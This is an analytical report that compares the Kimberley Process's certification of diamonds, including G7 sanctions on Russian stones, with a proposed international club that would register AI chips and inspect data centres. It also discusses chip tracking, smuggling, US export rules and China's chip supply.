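African producers can reasonably object that they are paying for a dispute with Russia. A parcel from Botswana already has a government certificate naming Botswana, but it must go through another origin check in Antwerp to enter the EU. The importer pays for the journey there and may pass some of the cost back to the producer through a lower price. People selling stones from small diggings may lose the most, because they have fewer records to show a cautious buyer. The producers' complaint that the EU is bypassing the Kimberley Process is also partly fair, because their governments can veto decisions in the Process but cannot veto EU sanctions.

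The European Commission presents the war itself as the threat to African producers. In a statement reported by EUalive on 8 December 2026, it argued that the war "casts a dark shadow" on the reputation of conflict-free diamonds and so harms the communities that depend on them. Separating Russian stones from African ones could help protect the African stones' reputation, as certificates were meant to do for Botswana's stones in 2003. But African producers would benefit only if the extra amount buyers paid for proven origin exceeded the cost of proving it.

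India's main difficulty is in its factories, where a company that cuts stones from several countries has to keep the Russian ones separate, and keep records its customers will accept, if it wants to sell to the G7. A large factory can dedicate a production line to Russian stones, but a small workshop may find it cheaper to give up either its Russian suppliers or its Western customers. India has not banned Russian diamonds, so the G7 relies on Indian companies to do much of the sorting.

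### Russia's claim that the scheme failed

On 30 November 2026, as the Kimberley plenary opened in New Delhi, Russia's finance ministry declared the G7's certification plan a failure. According to RBC's *Минфин заявил о провале инициативы G7 по сертификации алмазов* (2026), the ministry said the G7 had not managed to set up a separate check for Russian origin, and could not, because Russia was too important to the market.

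The Antwerp office has been checking and certifying rough diamonds since March 2024, but the EU has repeatedly postponed the system that would trace polished ones. Russia's deputy finance minister, Alexei Moiseev, said he could not imagine how anyone could check every diamond. He is wrong about rough diamonds, but his claim is stronger for polished ones. The present rules rely on documents and spot checks instead of checking every diamond.

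Moiseev also predicted that diamonds would cost more in G7 countries because the supply of Russian stones there was limited. This is hard to reconcile with the ministry's claim that the controls failed, since if they didn't work at all, Russian stones would keep entering and there would be no shortage. Both claims could be partly right if the ban stops honest traders from buying Russian stones, which raises their costs, while others get around it. Kommersant's report of his remarks gives no price figures to test the prediction.

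The Commission's statement of 8 December criticised the Kimberley Process and was not a direct reply to the ministry. The EU has kept adding sanctions, and in July 2026 it listed the First Diamond Company, an exporter founded by former ALROSA employees in May 2022, according to Vesti.ru's *Первая алмазная компания и ряд золотодобытчиков РФ оказались под санкциями ЕС*. These listings add to the ban on diamonds of Russian origin, which applies whichever company sells them.

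Russia is also changing how it sells diamonds. Under a decree described in IDEX Online's *Russia Curbs Open Rough Market, Introduces 8% Export Duty on Diamonds*, mining companies will have to offer their stones first to approved cutters in Yakutia and Smolensk. Russia will charge an 8 percent duty on most larger rough stones exported outside the Eurasian Economic Union (Russia and four neighbours). Both measures start in March 2027.

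The plan could bring more polishing work to Russia, but it might make the G7 ban easier to enforce. A stone polished in and exported from Smolensk comes directly from Russia, whereas one polished in India can share a factory with stones from Botswana. The duty would also make Russian rough diamonds less attractive to Indian buyers unless sellers lowered their prices to compensate.

### A buyers' ban that needs Kimberley certificates

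The Kimberley Process bans trade with outsiders, but a country can regain access by improving its controls and joining. The G7 ban is based on where the stones were mined and what the revenue might finance, so Russia cannot regain access to G7 markets by keeping better records.

| | Kimberley Process | G7 ban |
|---|---|---|
| Target | Rough diamonds from any non-participant | Diamonds from Russia |
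| Goods covered | Rough diamonds of any size | Rough and polished diamonds, with a limit of 0.5 carats for those processed elsewhere |
| Who sets the rules | All participants, by consensus | Each G7 government and the EU |
| What would restore access | Meeting the scheme's requirements | A decision by the sanctioning governments |
| Main proof | The exporting government's certificate | That certificate for rough stones; the importer's statement and evidence for polished ones |

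The legal basis also differs, because the WTO waiver covers trade with countries outside the Kimberley Process, and Russia is a participant. The EU would probably have to defend its ban under the WTO's security exception. Russia won the 2019 case against Ukraine on that ground, so it would be awkward for it to argue that the conflict was not serious enough to justify the ban.

The ban still depends on the Kimberley Process, which Russia helps to block. Antwerp uses Kimberley certificates from Botswana, Angola and the United Arab Emirates as evidence that rough stones are not Russian, and importers can use the certificates to support their statements about polished stones. If the EU left the Kimberley Process over Russia's membership, it would have to persuade each producing and trading country to provide similar evidence. Relying on the certificates also limits the EU's checks, because an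 official in Antwerp usually has to trust what another government has written about a stone's origin.

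## How would a certified-compute club be built, and where do chips differ from diamonds?

A certified-compute club would record every AI chip at the factory and let it go only to inspected data centres in member countries. No such club exists, but several people have proposed one, and the United States has tried parts of it. Chips are easier to control than diamonds in most respects, because very few companies make them and each chip can carry its own serial number. The biggest weakness is that a customer can use a chip remotely from another continent, or copy the model it trained.

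### Who has proposed it

The plan most like the Kimberley Process is *Chips for Peace* (O'Keefe, 2024), by Cullen O'Keefe, a lawyer who had worked at OpenAI. It proposes that the United States and its allies make three commitments. They would hold their most capable AI systems to common safety standards, share the benefits of AI with other members, and keep chips and cloud computing away from non-member states that might undercut the rules. Most states willing to accept all three could join. A central organisation would inspect members, who would also assess one another, as Kimberley members do. A member that broke the rules could lose access to both the chips and the leading AI systems.

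The Kimberley Process offers its members little besides access to a market. O'Keefe thought a chip club would have to offer more, such as subsidised AI models, computing capacity or cash, to make up for the burden of following the rules. He also saw a risk in offering these benefits, since a state could collect the chips and then leave the club.

A stricter plan is the draft treaty on the website for *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a 2025 book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares that calls for a halt to developing superhuman AI. According to the notes on the treaty's chip article, members could normally expect approval to buy AI chips, because inspectors would monitor their use, while outsiders could buy none. The treaty is more cautious about chipmaking machines, because a country could otherwise join, build a factory, leave, and go on making chips for years. If monitoring and anti-smuggling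 measures proved unworkable, the notes suggest governments could stop production of new AI chips altogether.

The UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI*, a brief that does not represent UN policy, describes a system built around cloud companies. A developer would notify its government or an international body before training a highly capable model, and the cloud company would check the notification before supplying the computing power. Governments could restrict this computing power to certified developers from participating countries. The system would certify the developers who use the chips, whereas the Kimberley Process certifies parcels of diamonds.

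Each of these plans depends on knowing where the chips are. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) suggests an international registry of AI chips. Manufacturers would give each chip a unique identifier, and sellers and resellers would report every transfer.

### One shipment of 10,000 chips

In a hypothetical example, Malaysia belongs to the club and a cloud company in Johor orders 10,000 AI chips.

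The chips begin in Taiwan, where one plant makes the processors and another joins them to their memory and tests them. During testing, the manufacturer gives each chip a serial number, stores a secret key inside it, and enters the number and the owner's name in the club's registry. Inspectors also count the parts going in to make sure the plant doesn't produce extra, unregistered chips. If each chip needs eight stacks of memory, 80,000 stacks should yield nearly 10,000 chips, allowing for some that fail the tests.

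Meanwhile, the Malaysian regulator inspects the data centre's guards, network security, customer records and electricity supply. With their servers and cooling, 10,000 recent chips would need roughly 15 to 20 megawatts, so the regulator would question a company that claimed to run them on a two-megawatt connection. The club's own inspectors repeat part of the work, because Malaysia's government may want the investment and the Kimberley Process has shown that governments can be unreliable when they certify their own industries.

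The chips then go to a factory that builds them into 1,250 servers, eight chips to a server, and the servers go on to Johor. Each company confirms which numbers it has received and remains responsible for those chips until the next company confirms receipt. The cloud company can later resell some of the chips, but only to another certified data centre in a member country.

A year later, the company has to account for all of them:

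*chips received = running + spare + returned or destroyed + resold*

It might report 10,000 = 9,600 + 250 + 150 + 0. The same test works poorly for diamonds, because countries don't report their stocks and cutting changes a stone's weight. Chips come in whole units, and a shortfall of one means a particular chip is missing.

Inspectors could check this with a random sample. Suppose somebody has removed 1,000 of the 10,000 chips. If the inspectors pick 44 numbers at random and ask to see those chips, the chance that none is missing is about 0.9⁴⁴, or 1 percent. To be equally sure of noticing that 100 had gone, they would have to check about 450, still less than 5 percent of the total.

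This works only if the chips stay where they are after the inspectors leave. *Technology to Secure the AI Chip Supply Chain* (2024), from the Washington think tank CNAS, mentions a reported case in which a smuggler used a Malaysian front company to buy 2,400 chips from a reseller, put them in a Malaysian data centre to deceive inspectors, and then sent them on to China. The club would therefore need surprise visits and a way to locate the chips between them.

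### Finding a chip from a distance

CNAS describes a method that uses the speed of light. A trusted server sends a message to the chip, which signs a reply with its secret key. The time this takes sets a limit on how far away the chip can be:

*greatest possible distance = speed of light × round-trip time ÷ 2*

Light travels about 300 kilometres in a thousandth of a second. If a chip in Johor answers a server in Singapore within five thousandths of a second, it is at most 750 kilometres away, because the signal has to travel there and back. The Chinese island of Hainan is about 2,000 kilometres from Singapore, so the chip cannot be there or on the Chinese mainland. A slower reply proves very little, because a busy network can also delay a reply from a nearby chip.

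Location verification is accurate to about 20 miles at best, according to an estimate by Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology reported in Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026). That is enough to distinguish Malaysia from China, but not always Malaysia from Singapore, or the certified data centre from a nearby warehouse.

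Smugglers cannot make a signal travel faster than light, but they might extract the key from a chip and let another device answer in its place. CNAS warns that manufacturers don't normally design commercial chips to resist a well-funded attacker with physical access to them. Smugglers could also keep the chips off the internet. The registry would then show 1,000 chips not responding, but by the time inspectors reached Johor, the chips could be running somewhere else.

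An operating licence would deal with silent chips. The chip would need a valid licence to run, and would slow down or stop once it had done the amount of work the licence allowed. But whoever issues the licences could switch off another country's data centres. Governments that rely on those data centres for hospitals or banks may well refuse to accept licensing, and the UN advisers expect some governments to see even milder checks as intrusive.

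Finding out what the chips are doing is harder still. CNAS suggests limiting how many chips can exchange data at high speed, so that a buyer could run ordinary services but not combine thousands of chips to train a leading model. The UN advisers also discuss tamper-detecting meters that record how much power the chips use and how much data they exchange, without reading it. Experts disagree widely about whether hardware checks could work between rival states. The most optimistic estimate is that reaching production at scale would take two years and tens of millions of dollars, and the most pessimistic is that it can't be done. A club that started soon would have to rely mostly on audits and cloud companies' records.

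### What would suspension cost a member?

Suppose inspectors trace 1,000 of the chips to a country outside the club, and Malaysia refuses to investigate. The club stops all deliveries to Malaysia, and manufacturers stop replacing broken chips and updating the software. But the 9,000 chips still in Johor keep running, so the penalty takes effect more slowly than a diamond suspension, which ends an exporter's lawful sales at once.

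A simple model gives an idea of how slowly. Suppose a country has equal numbers of chips of every age, each chip lasts *L* years, and the other members double their computing power every year. After *t* years without deliveries:

*share of its chips still working = 1 − t/L*

*its position relative to the others, compared with the start = (1 − t/L) ÷ 2ᵗ*

If chips last four years, half of the country's chips still work after two years, but its computing power relative to the other members has fallen to an eighth of what it was. In practice the country would probably keep old chips running longer than four years and spend more on electricity and repairs.

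A suspended country's remaining chips could still be dangerous even as it falls behind. CNAS points out that better algorithms steadily reduce the hardware needed for any particular capability. If the requirement halves every year and the country learns the new methods, then after two years half of its original chips could do twice as much as the full set could at the start (½ × 4 = 2). Suspension would therefore work better against a government that wants to keep up with the leading AI developers than against one that wants a particular dangerous capability.

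### Few makers and numbered units

| | Rough diamonds | AI chips |
|---|---|---|
| Producers | Large mines and a great many small diggings | A few companies |
| Source of the club's leverage | Access to buyers | Access to suppliers |
| Identification | No agreed test of origin, and dealers mix stones | A serial number and a secret key |
| Useful life | Practically unlimited | A few years |
| What the owner does with it | Sells it or has it polished | Runs it, or rents out its time |
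| What escapes the controls | Polished stones | Rented computing and copied models |

Nvidia, an American company, designs most AI chips, and the Taiwanese company TSMC makes about 90 percent of the most advanced ones. TSMC depends on machines that only ASML, in the Netherlands, can build. Two or three companies dominate the market for the special memory these chips use. O'Keefe estimated that the United States and its democratic allies contribute more than 90 percent of the supply chain's total value.

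The Kimberley Process needed dozens of governments from the start and had to give each of them a veto. A chip club could begin with the United States, Taiwan, the Netherlands, South Korea and Japan, which could agree on the rules first and admit buyers later without giving each new member a veto. Buyers might reasonably resent this. Carnegie Endowment (2024) used the term "strategy of control" for a policy of keeping the most advanced AI within a small club of American allies, and a chip club could look much the same to a country such as Brazil.

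With so few suppliers, the club would also depend heavily on each one. If Washington decided to sell to an outsider, the other members could do little except withhold parts from American companies. This worry is realistic because the United States still allows some sales to China of Nvidia's H200, a chip one generation older than its Blackwell line. Nash (2026), in *Trump Just Got Handed a Warning From Both Parties*, reported that documents showed the administration had approved huge chip sales to Chinese companies. The suppliers would also have less leverage if China learned to make comparable chips in large numbers.

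Chips are harder to hide than diamonds once they are in use. A dealer can carry a fortune in diamonds in his pocket or leave them in a safe for ten years. Chips earn money only while they are running, and thousands of them together need a large building, a lot of electricity and constant cooling. They also lose value quickly, so a smuggler can't wait for inspectors to lose interest. They are easier to hide in transit, when they are just crates of electronics.

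### Renting compute and copying models

The Kimberley Process loses track of a diamond when a factory polishes it. A chip club could similarly lose control of how its chips are used, even if every chip stayed at its registered location. A company in a non-member country could rent the Johor data centre over the internet, train a model there and download the result, and inspectors would still find all 10,000 chips in place.

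The UN advisers name renting compute in other jurisdictions as a way around controls that depend on location or shipment tracking. The United States recently tried to close this gap. Faisal (2026), in *Nvidia Now Demands Customer Lists From Neoclouds Before Handing Over GPUs*, describes a Commerce Department rule that took effect on 19 November 2026. Data centres abroad now need an American licence to supply more than 12 million points of processing performance to companies headquartered in China. Those already above the limit have until 17 February 2027.

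If these points are the unit that American export rules have used since 2023, Nvidia's 2022 H100 chip scores about 15,800. A data centre could then rent about 760 H100s to Chinese companies without a licence, which is less than 8 percent of the chips at a 10,000-chip site. Unless regulators add up rentals at different sites, a company could stay under the limit at each of ten data centres and still use about 7,500 chips. Chips spread across sites are less useful for training one large model, but they can run many copies of a finished one. A customer might also hide behind a shell company, which CNAS says costs a few thousand dollars to set up online.

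A club might still prefer renting chips to outsiders over selling them, because a cloud company can cut off a customer the same day, whereas a diamond cutter can't take back a polished stone after shipping it. The draft treaty would let outsiders rent chips in member countries for roughly this reason. According to its notes, the chips would stay under monitoring, and members could ban such rentals later if they had to. Legal rentals would also give outsiders less reason to smuggle. But the cloud company would need to know who its customers were and roughly what they were doing, and it would lose income each time it turned one away.

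A finished model is harder to control than rented chip time. Its abilities are in its weights, the numbers that training has adjusted. A trillion weights, stored at one byte each, fill one terabyte, which fits on a portable drive. Anyone who copies the file has the product of months of work by thousands of chips, and the original owner still has it too. The comparison with polishing understates this problem, because a smuggler who launders one diamond has only one diamond to sell.

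The thief would still need chips to run the model, so the club would keep some influence over how widely an outsider could use it. That influence would offer less protection if a few copies were enough to do serious harm. O'Keefe therefore wanted members to impose cybersecurity rules on companies that hold the weights of dangerous models. Such rules can't help when a developer publishes the weights on purpose, so the club would also have to decide which models its members could release.

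### What the United States has tried

The AI Diffusion Framework, which the Biden administration issued in January 2025, was the closest any government has come to a chip club. It sorted countries into three groups, according to Carnegie Endowment (2025). Eighteen close allies faced almost no restrictions. Countries under American arms embargoes, including China and Russia, could not buy advanced chips at all. Most other countries could each import up to roughly 50,000 advanced chips through 2027, plus any allowed under the rule's exceptions and special approvals. The rule also covered the weights of the most advanced models, unless developers had published them.

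A country in the middle group could raise its limit by signing an agreement with Washington, so the rule rewarded cooperation. But Washington alone chose the groups, and no country could enter the top one just by meeting a published standard. Latvia, Estonia and Lithuania were in the middle group although they are NATO allies. Turkel's *US AI Leadership Needs Smarter Controls* reported that critics, including the American chip industry's association, thought the system unrealistic and unenforceable. The Trump administration announced on 13 May 2025 that it would withdraw the rule, two days before companies had to comply with most of it.

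Another measure, validated end-user status, is more like the certification step in the Johor example. In 2024 the Commerce Department opened this status to data centres abroad. An approved operator could import controlled chips without a licence for each shipment, in return for security checks, regular reports and possible inspections. The Diffusion Framework would have added versions for much larger numbers of chips.

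Since then the United States has relied more on promoting its technology and on agreements with individual countries. An executive order of July 2025 set up the American AI Exports Program to help industry groups sell packages of chips, models and services abroad. The same month, CNAS (2025) urged Washington to keep building secure data centres with the United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia, with safeguards to stop either country from overtaking the United States in computing power. Jerusalem Strategic Tribune's *A Peace Etched in Silicon* (2026) reports that Israel and Qatar joined an American-led diplomatic framework related to AI within 48 hours of each other in January 2026. Such groups of countries could become the core of a club if their members agreed on common inspections and all refused to supply outsiders.

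Congress, meanwhile, has concentrated on China. Faisal (2026), in *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China*, reports that three bills were due to join the annual defence bill, which Congress has passed every year for more than half a century. Senator Tim Scott, the last lawmaker whose approval the three bills needed, gave it on 3 December 2026.

| Measure | What it does | Position on 5 December 2026 |
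|---|---|---|
| AI Diffusion Framework | Put countries in three groups and limited sales to the middle one | Withdrawn in May 2025 |
| Validated end-user status | Approves particular data centres abroad | The larger versions ended with the Diffusion Framework |
| American AI Exports Program | Promotes packages of American AI technology | An export programme with no club rules |
| Remote-access rule | Requires licences for large rentals to Chinese companies | In force since 19 November 2026 |
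| Chip Security Act | Requires checks on where exported chips are | Due to join the defence bill; not yet law |
| AI Overwatch Act | Bans Blackwell-class sales to China for at least 18 months | Due to join the defence bill; not yet law |
| MATCH Act | Restricts chipmaking machines and gives allies 150 days to align their controls | Due to join the defence bill; not yet law |

The Chip Security Act would do the most to help a future club because it covers chips sent to any foreign country, but it may require less than its name suggests. Under the version that a House committee passed in March 2026, quoted in Rehman's *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (2026), the Commerce Department would have up to a year to require a security mechanism and could choose which kind, such as location signals or "periodic" audits. Rehman, who claims no legal expertise, objects that inspections need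 to be random or at very short notice, because otherwise the owner can move the evidence before inspectors arrive. The case of the 2,400 chips supports her objection. The bill would also allow attestations by companies, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). If the department accepted those alone, the result would resemble the diamond industry's warranties.

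The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the bill's tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Bill Foster, a congressman who co-sponsored the bill, said Nvidia's representatives had told him privately that the company could meet them. Foster had nothing in writing, and Nvidia did not respond to reporters' questions. But on 30 November 2026 Nvidia announced its own tracking requirement, which makes his account more believable, at least for tracking a chip's rough location. Foster plans a stricter bill that would require a licence to operate advanced chips.

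*Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling* (Martin, 2026) reports that Nvidia's new policy requires specialist AI cloud companies outside the United States to use its Fleet Intelligence software. Voltgrid News reported that the software covered 100,000 chips and that Nvidia had not said when the requirement would start. Faisal, citing The Information, writes that Nvidia also demands these companies' customer lists before allocating chips to them.

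The nearest thing to a certified data centre may soon be one that Nvidia has approved. A company can introduce an approval rule much faster than governments can negotiate one, and Nvidia's customers have few other suppliers. But Nvidia also has a conflict of interest, since it earns money from the sales it is supposed to police. Demand for its chips currently exceeds supply, so turning away a doubtful buyer costs it little, but it might be less strict in a slump.

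### How many chips go astray?

Nobody has a reliable count of smuggled AI chips. In 2025 CNAS estimated that smugglers brought between 10,000 and several hundred thousand into China during 2024. Even the lowest figure is as large as the Johor shipment.

Individual cases suggest the trade can be large. In March 2026 the US Justice Department charged three people with illegally moving $2.5 billion of American servers and AI technology to China, according to the Russian state news agency Sputnik, which cited NBC. If a chip and its share of the server cost about $40,000, the total would equal roughly 60,000 chips. The charges are allegations, however, and the $2.5 billion may include other equipment.

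Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, acknowledged to senators on 3 December 2026 that people were smuggling computers with his company's chips into China. The Commerce Department had restricted seven Asian companies the previous month, Nash reported, and federal investigators were looking into whether chips had been unlawfully rerouted. CNAS says that exporters and officials cannot reliably know who holds a chip after it leaves the country. With a registry, they would at least know how many chips had stopped reporting and who had last signed for them.

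## Could a certified-compute club leave out China, or work with China inside?

A chip club could probably leave out China for some years, because Chinese factories cannot yet make enough good AI chips to replace foreign ones. But its safety rules would not bind Chinese developers, whose best public models are only months behind American ones. Admitting China could bring those developers and Huawei's chip production under the rules, but Beijing would then help decide how to enforce them. So far the US and Chinese governments have agreed to talk about AI incidents and to keep humans involved in military decisions, which are much smaller commitments than letting each other inspect their data centres.

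### An open standard or a list of rivals

A chip club could be open to any country that qualifies, as the Kimberley Process is on paper. It would publish a standard for registering chips, inspecting data centres and renting out compute, and China would stay outside only while it refused or failed to meet that standard. A club run like today's export controls would exclude China by name as a rival, and better record-keeping would not get China in, just as it cannot get Russian diamonds back into G7 markets.

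An open standard suits governments that worry about dangerous uses of AI by anyone, including one another, while a list of rivals suits governments that want China to have less computing power however it behaves. A government of the second kind would not want China to meet an open standard, so it might push for one that China was sure to refuse, such as letting American officials search any data centre without notice.

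A genuine offer could be useful even if China turned it down. Brazil or Indonesia would find it harder to dismiss the club as an alliance against China, and Chinese companies that wanted chips would have a reason to lobby Beijing to join.

The United States currently restricts access to compute by listing countries. Its November 2026 rule on rented compute applies to customers based in countries under an American arms embargo, including China, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). The same rule requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand because of the risk of diversion, though it exempts qualifying American-owned buyers. An open club could offer these five countries a way off the list if they accepted inspections.

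### What the two countries withhold from each other

The United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022. In January 2026 it relaxed the rules for chips just below the best, such as Nvidia's H200. Officials had normally refused licences for these chips but now decide case by case (Tang and Tran, 2026, *A Changing Export Control Landscape*). Sellers must certify that the sales will not delay American orders, and total shipments to China may not exceed half of equivalent shipments to American users. Buyers may not let unauthorised outsiders use the chips remotely. The chips must also pass through a testing laboratory in the United States, where the government collects a 25 percent tariff.

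From December 2025 to May 2026, American officials approved licences for more than 879,000 Nvidia and AMD chips, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Records Show Approvals for More Than 879,000 AI Chips for China* (2026). The records list these chips as "Approved, not shipped". The congressional committee that released the records highlighted four Chinese companies, all on the Pentagon's list of alleged military-backed firms, according to Deccan Chronicle's *US Approved Nearly 900,000 AI Chips Sales To China In Six Months* (2026).

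*US says Nvidia’s H200 exports to China remain ‘trivial’ despite approvals* (Quaggin, 2026) quotes an American official who said in July that only a "very small quantity" of the chips had reached mainland China and Hong Kong. Nvidia then sold $2.4 billion of licensed H200-generation products to China in the quarter that ended on 25 October. But on 17 November it said it had stopped shipping them and gave no reason, according to AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026).

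By then Beijing was holding back large-scale imports, and about 600,000 H200s were reportedly waiting in Hong Kong. That number is hard to reconcile with Nvidia's $2.4 billion in sales, which would come to only $4,000 per chip, far less than an H200 costs. Nvidia may not have counted most of the chips as sold, or the reported number may be too high.

Beijing apparently wants to protect demand for Chinese chips. Tang and Tran cite reports that Beijing tied some import approvals to minimum purchases of domestic chips. The Georgetown researcher Jacob Feldgoise gave a similar explanation in Technopolis News' *Nvidia halts H200 chip sales to China after Huang's exit* (2026).

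China is also tightening its own export controls. On 16 October 2026 it published a draft that would ban exports of 14 more technologies and restrict 26 others. Global Times' *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026) reports that 23 of the 40 concern AI. The draft would ban exports of the core technology of large models trained on sensitive national data, and of AI agents that serve defence, critical infrastructure or core government work. It also lists design technology for some advanced AI chips. Yicai Global's *China Proposes Export Controls on 40 AI, Biomedicine, and Solar Techs* (2026) describes the revision as routine and not aimed at any country.

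The United States and China treat remote access differently. The American rule is meant to align controls on rented compute with those on chip shipments, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026). China's draft distinguishes transferring a technology from providing access to it and leaves some digital services outside its controls on large models, as EconoTimes' *China Drafts Controls on 23 AI Technologies, Separates Service Access* (2026) explains. China could therefore keep selling AI services abroad while protecting the technology behind them. A joint club would have to settle this difference before writing rules for cloud companies.

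### How many chips can China make?

No official total seems to be available, but Tang and Tran report some researchers' estimate that the January policy would let Chinese buyers purchase just under a million H200s, more than twice the number of comparable chips that Chinese factories would make in 2026. If that forecast and the report from Hong Kong are both roughly right, Beijing was keeping out more computing power than Chinese factories would produce in a year.

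Huawei, the leading Chinese supplier, cannot keep up with demand. It recently raised the price of its Ascend 950DT chip by 60 percent, blaming a tight supply of components, according to The Straits Times' *Huawei set to unveil China’s best answer to Nvidia AI chip reign* (2026). One customer, the AI company DeepSeek, plans to install at least 160,000 of these chips in a single data centre in Inner Mongolia. Huawei is also exploring sales to Malaysia and Egypt, but one of its chairmen admitted that it could barely supply China and could not expand abroad soon, according to Taiwanese outlet 三立新聞網's *中國輝達？華為喊AI晶片將提前上市* (2026).

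Memory is one of the main bottlenecks. American controls have cut Chinese chipmakers off from the latest AI memory made by SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron. Huawei now designs its own memory but has said little about how much it can produce. Its next large system will link 4,096 chips instead of the planned 15,488. An expert quoted in the Taiwanese report connects this cut to shortages of memory and factory capacity.

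Chinese chipmakers also lack the best foreign manufacturing equipment. Huawei tries to compensate by linking many weaker chips, which works well only if the chips can exchange data quickly. AsiaOne's *China's Huawei sets 2027 launch for new AI chips* (2026) reports that Huawei has shipped more than 1,000 linked systems to over 370 customers. Huawei plans new chips for the first and third quarters of 2027 and another generation in 2028. Each generation is supposed to double the computing power of the last.

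Chinese models trail their American rivals by much less than Chinese chips do. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (December 2026), Sebastian Raschka used scores from the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis to compare models whose weights anyone can download with the best closed models available to the public. By his calculation, the best downloadable model on 3 December, China's Kimi K3.1 Pro, was about three months behind.

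That three-month gap arose under controls with large holes in them, so it does not measure what China could do with only its own chips. The Straits Times reports that leading Chinese laboratories still train largely on Nvidia hardware and use domestic chips mainly to run the finished models. Technopolis News goes further and says every leading Chinese model shows signs of training on Nvidia's banned Blackwell-generation chips, possibly in data centres abroad. Tighter controls might therefore widen the gap.

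### What would exclusion cost a Chinese buyer?

For a diamond seller, exclusion costs no more than the cheapest way around it. The same reasoning applies to a chip buyer. Let *Q* be the amount of computing the buyer wants and *p* the club's price for each unit. The alternatives are domestic chips at price *h*, rented compute at *r* and diverted chips at *g*. If all of these prices are above the club's, then:

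*cost of exclusion = Q × (the smallest of h, r and g, minus p)*

This works only if the cheapest substitute is available in unlimited quantities. Every substitute is in limited supply, so buyers would use up the cheapest, move on to the next and eventually go without.

Suppose Chinese companies want 100 units of computing. Each unit costs $1 million from the club and is worth $3 million to them. A rented unit costs $1.2 million, a domestic one $1.5 million and a diverted one $2 million. With these invented numbers, the cost of exclusion depends mainly on how many units are available:

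| Situation | Rented | Domestic | Diverted | Unmet | Cost of exclusion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All three substitutes available | 30 | 40 | 10 | 20 | $76 million |
| No rentals | 0 | 40 | 10 | 50 | $130 million |
| No rentals, domestic supply doubled | 0 | 80 | 10 | 10 | $70 million |

If Chinese companies could rent all 100 units, exclusion would cost only $20 million. Ending rentals nearly doubles the cost in the table, but doubling domestic output then more than cancels that increase. Controls on memory and chipmaking machines slow the growth of domestic output, so they could matter as much as controls on finished chips. A club would need the Netherlands, Japan and South Korea to keep applying those controls.

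The new American rule makes renting harder. Its limit covers data centres together if they are linked to work as one system, but customers could still spread their work over unconnected sites. Tang and Tran report that if a company could split a job ten ways, regulators might have to set the limit ten times lower to catch the split job. They would then have to watch many more ordinary customers, including universities and start-ups.

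Diversion is harder to measure. The Straits Times describes smuggling of Nvidia's best chips into China as "modest" in quantity, while CNAS estimated that up to several hundred thousand chips of all kinds were smuggled in 2024. American and Singaporean authorities have investigated Megaspeed, a Singapore company suspected of diverting chips to China. Megaspeed also supplied Chinese companies with compute from data centres in Southeast Asia, so a club that looked only for missing chips could have overlooked part of its business.

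### Does exclusion buy time and leverage?

Supporters of exclusion can point to the shortage in China. The H200 is about six times as powerful as the H20, the best Nvidia chip China could previously buy legally, according to Tang and Tran. Critics of the January policy expected sales on this scale to help China catch up, and Fudan University's *The Trump Administration's New AI Export Review Shift* (2026) summarises two of their arguments. Maxwell Roberts, of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, warned that the sales could greatly enlarge China's stock of compute and speed up its military modernisation. Janet Egan and James Sanders of CNAS thought exporting every newly eligible chip could narrow the technological gap.

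Their case for delay is fairly strong. A developer that cannot get enough chips has to train fewer models, run fewer experiments or serve fewer customers, even if its engineers are excellent. The delay improves safety only if the members use it for work such as improving their tests or securing their models against theft.

The argument for leverage partly conflicts with the argument for delay. The club can use chips as leverage only if it is willing to sell them when China accepts its conditions, but never selling them would gain the most time. Beijing's reluctance to admit H200s also suggests that China would not concede much for older chips. It might concede more for newer ones, but Congress is moving to ban their sale.

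The threat also has to be credible. In November 2026 the Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said the Commerce Department had been late to restrict chip exports to Megaspeed. President Trump suggested that the commerce secretary might have delayed to avoid a "blow up" in relations with China, according to ABC News' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access to American AI* (2026). If the club's leading supplier relaxes enforcement whenever it wants a trade truce, other members have less reason to give up their own sales.

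### Does it speed up substitution?

Exclusion gives Chinese companies a reason to buy from Huawei, and their money helps Huawei improve. AsiaOne reports that American controls helped make Huawei a prominent supplier. The Fudan analysis suggests that a complete cutoff could speed up the replacement of American chips, whereas limited sales of weaker chips could keep foreign competitors behind. Tang and Tran argue that monitoring makes foreign governments more worried about espionage, so each new condition on sales can shorten how long they depend on American chips.

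This argument got a partial test in 2026, when Washington allowed H200 sales and Beijing kept restricting imports and promoting domestic chips. Renewed access evidently did not stop China from replacing American chips with its own. But the offer came after more than three years of controls, which may have convinced Chinese officials that they could not rely on American suppliers. Exclusion probably did speed up China's efforts to make its own chips, and a later policy change in Washington could not easily reverse that.

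Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) makes a different case against relying on exclusion, arguing that smuggling is widespread and that developers can use better algorithms to get more from each chip. Its main example is DeepSeek, which released a strong model far more cheaply than its American competitors. It recommends combining chip controls with limits on large training runs and checks on who can use powerful models through the cloud.

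The DeepSeek example shows that exclusion cannot stop progress, but it is weaker evidence that chips no longer matter. DeepSeek still relies largely on Nvidia chips for training, and it plans to buy very large numbers of Huawei chips. Better algorithms also help companies that have more chips. Chatham House itself accepts that the controls have limited Chinese companies' computing resources.

### Why safety rules may need China's consent

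A club without China can set rules only for its own developers. Suppose it requires six months of safety testing before release, and Chinese developers are three months behind American ones. A Chinese company could then release an equally capable model three months before the American model came out, without comparable testing. If it published the weights, people in member countries could download them too.

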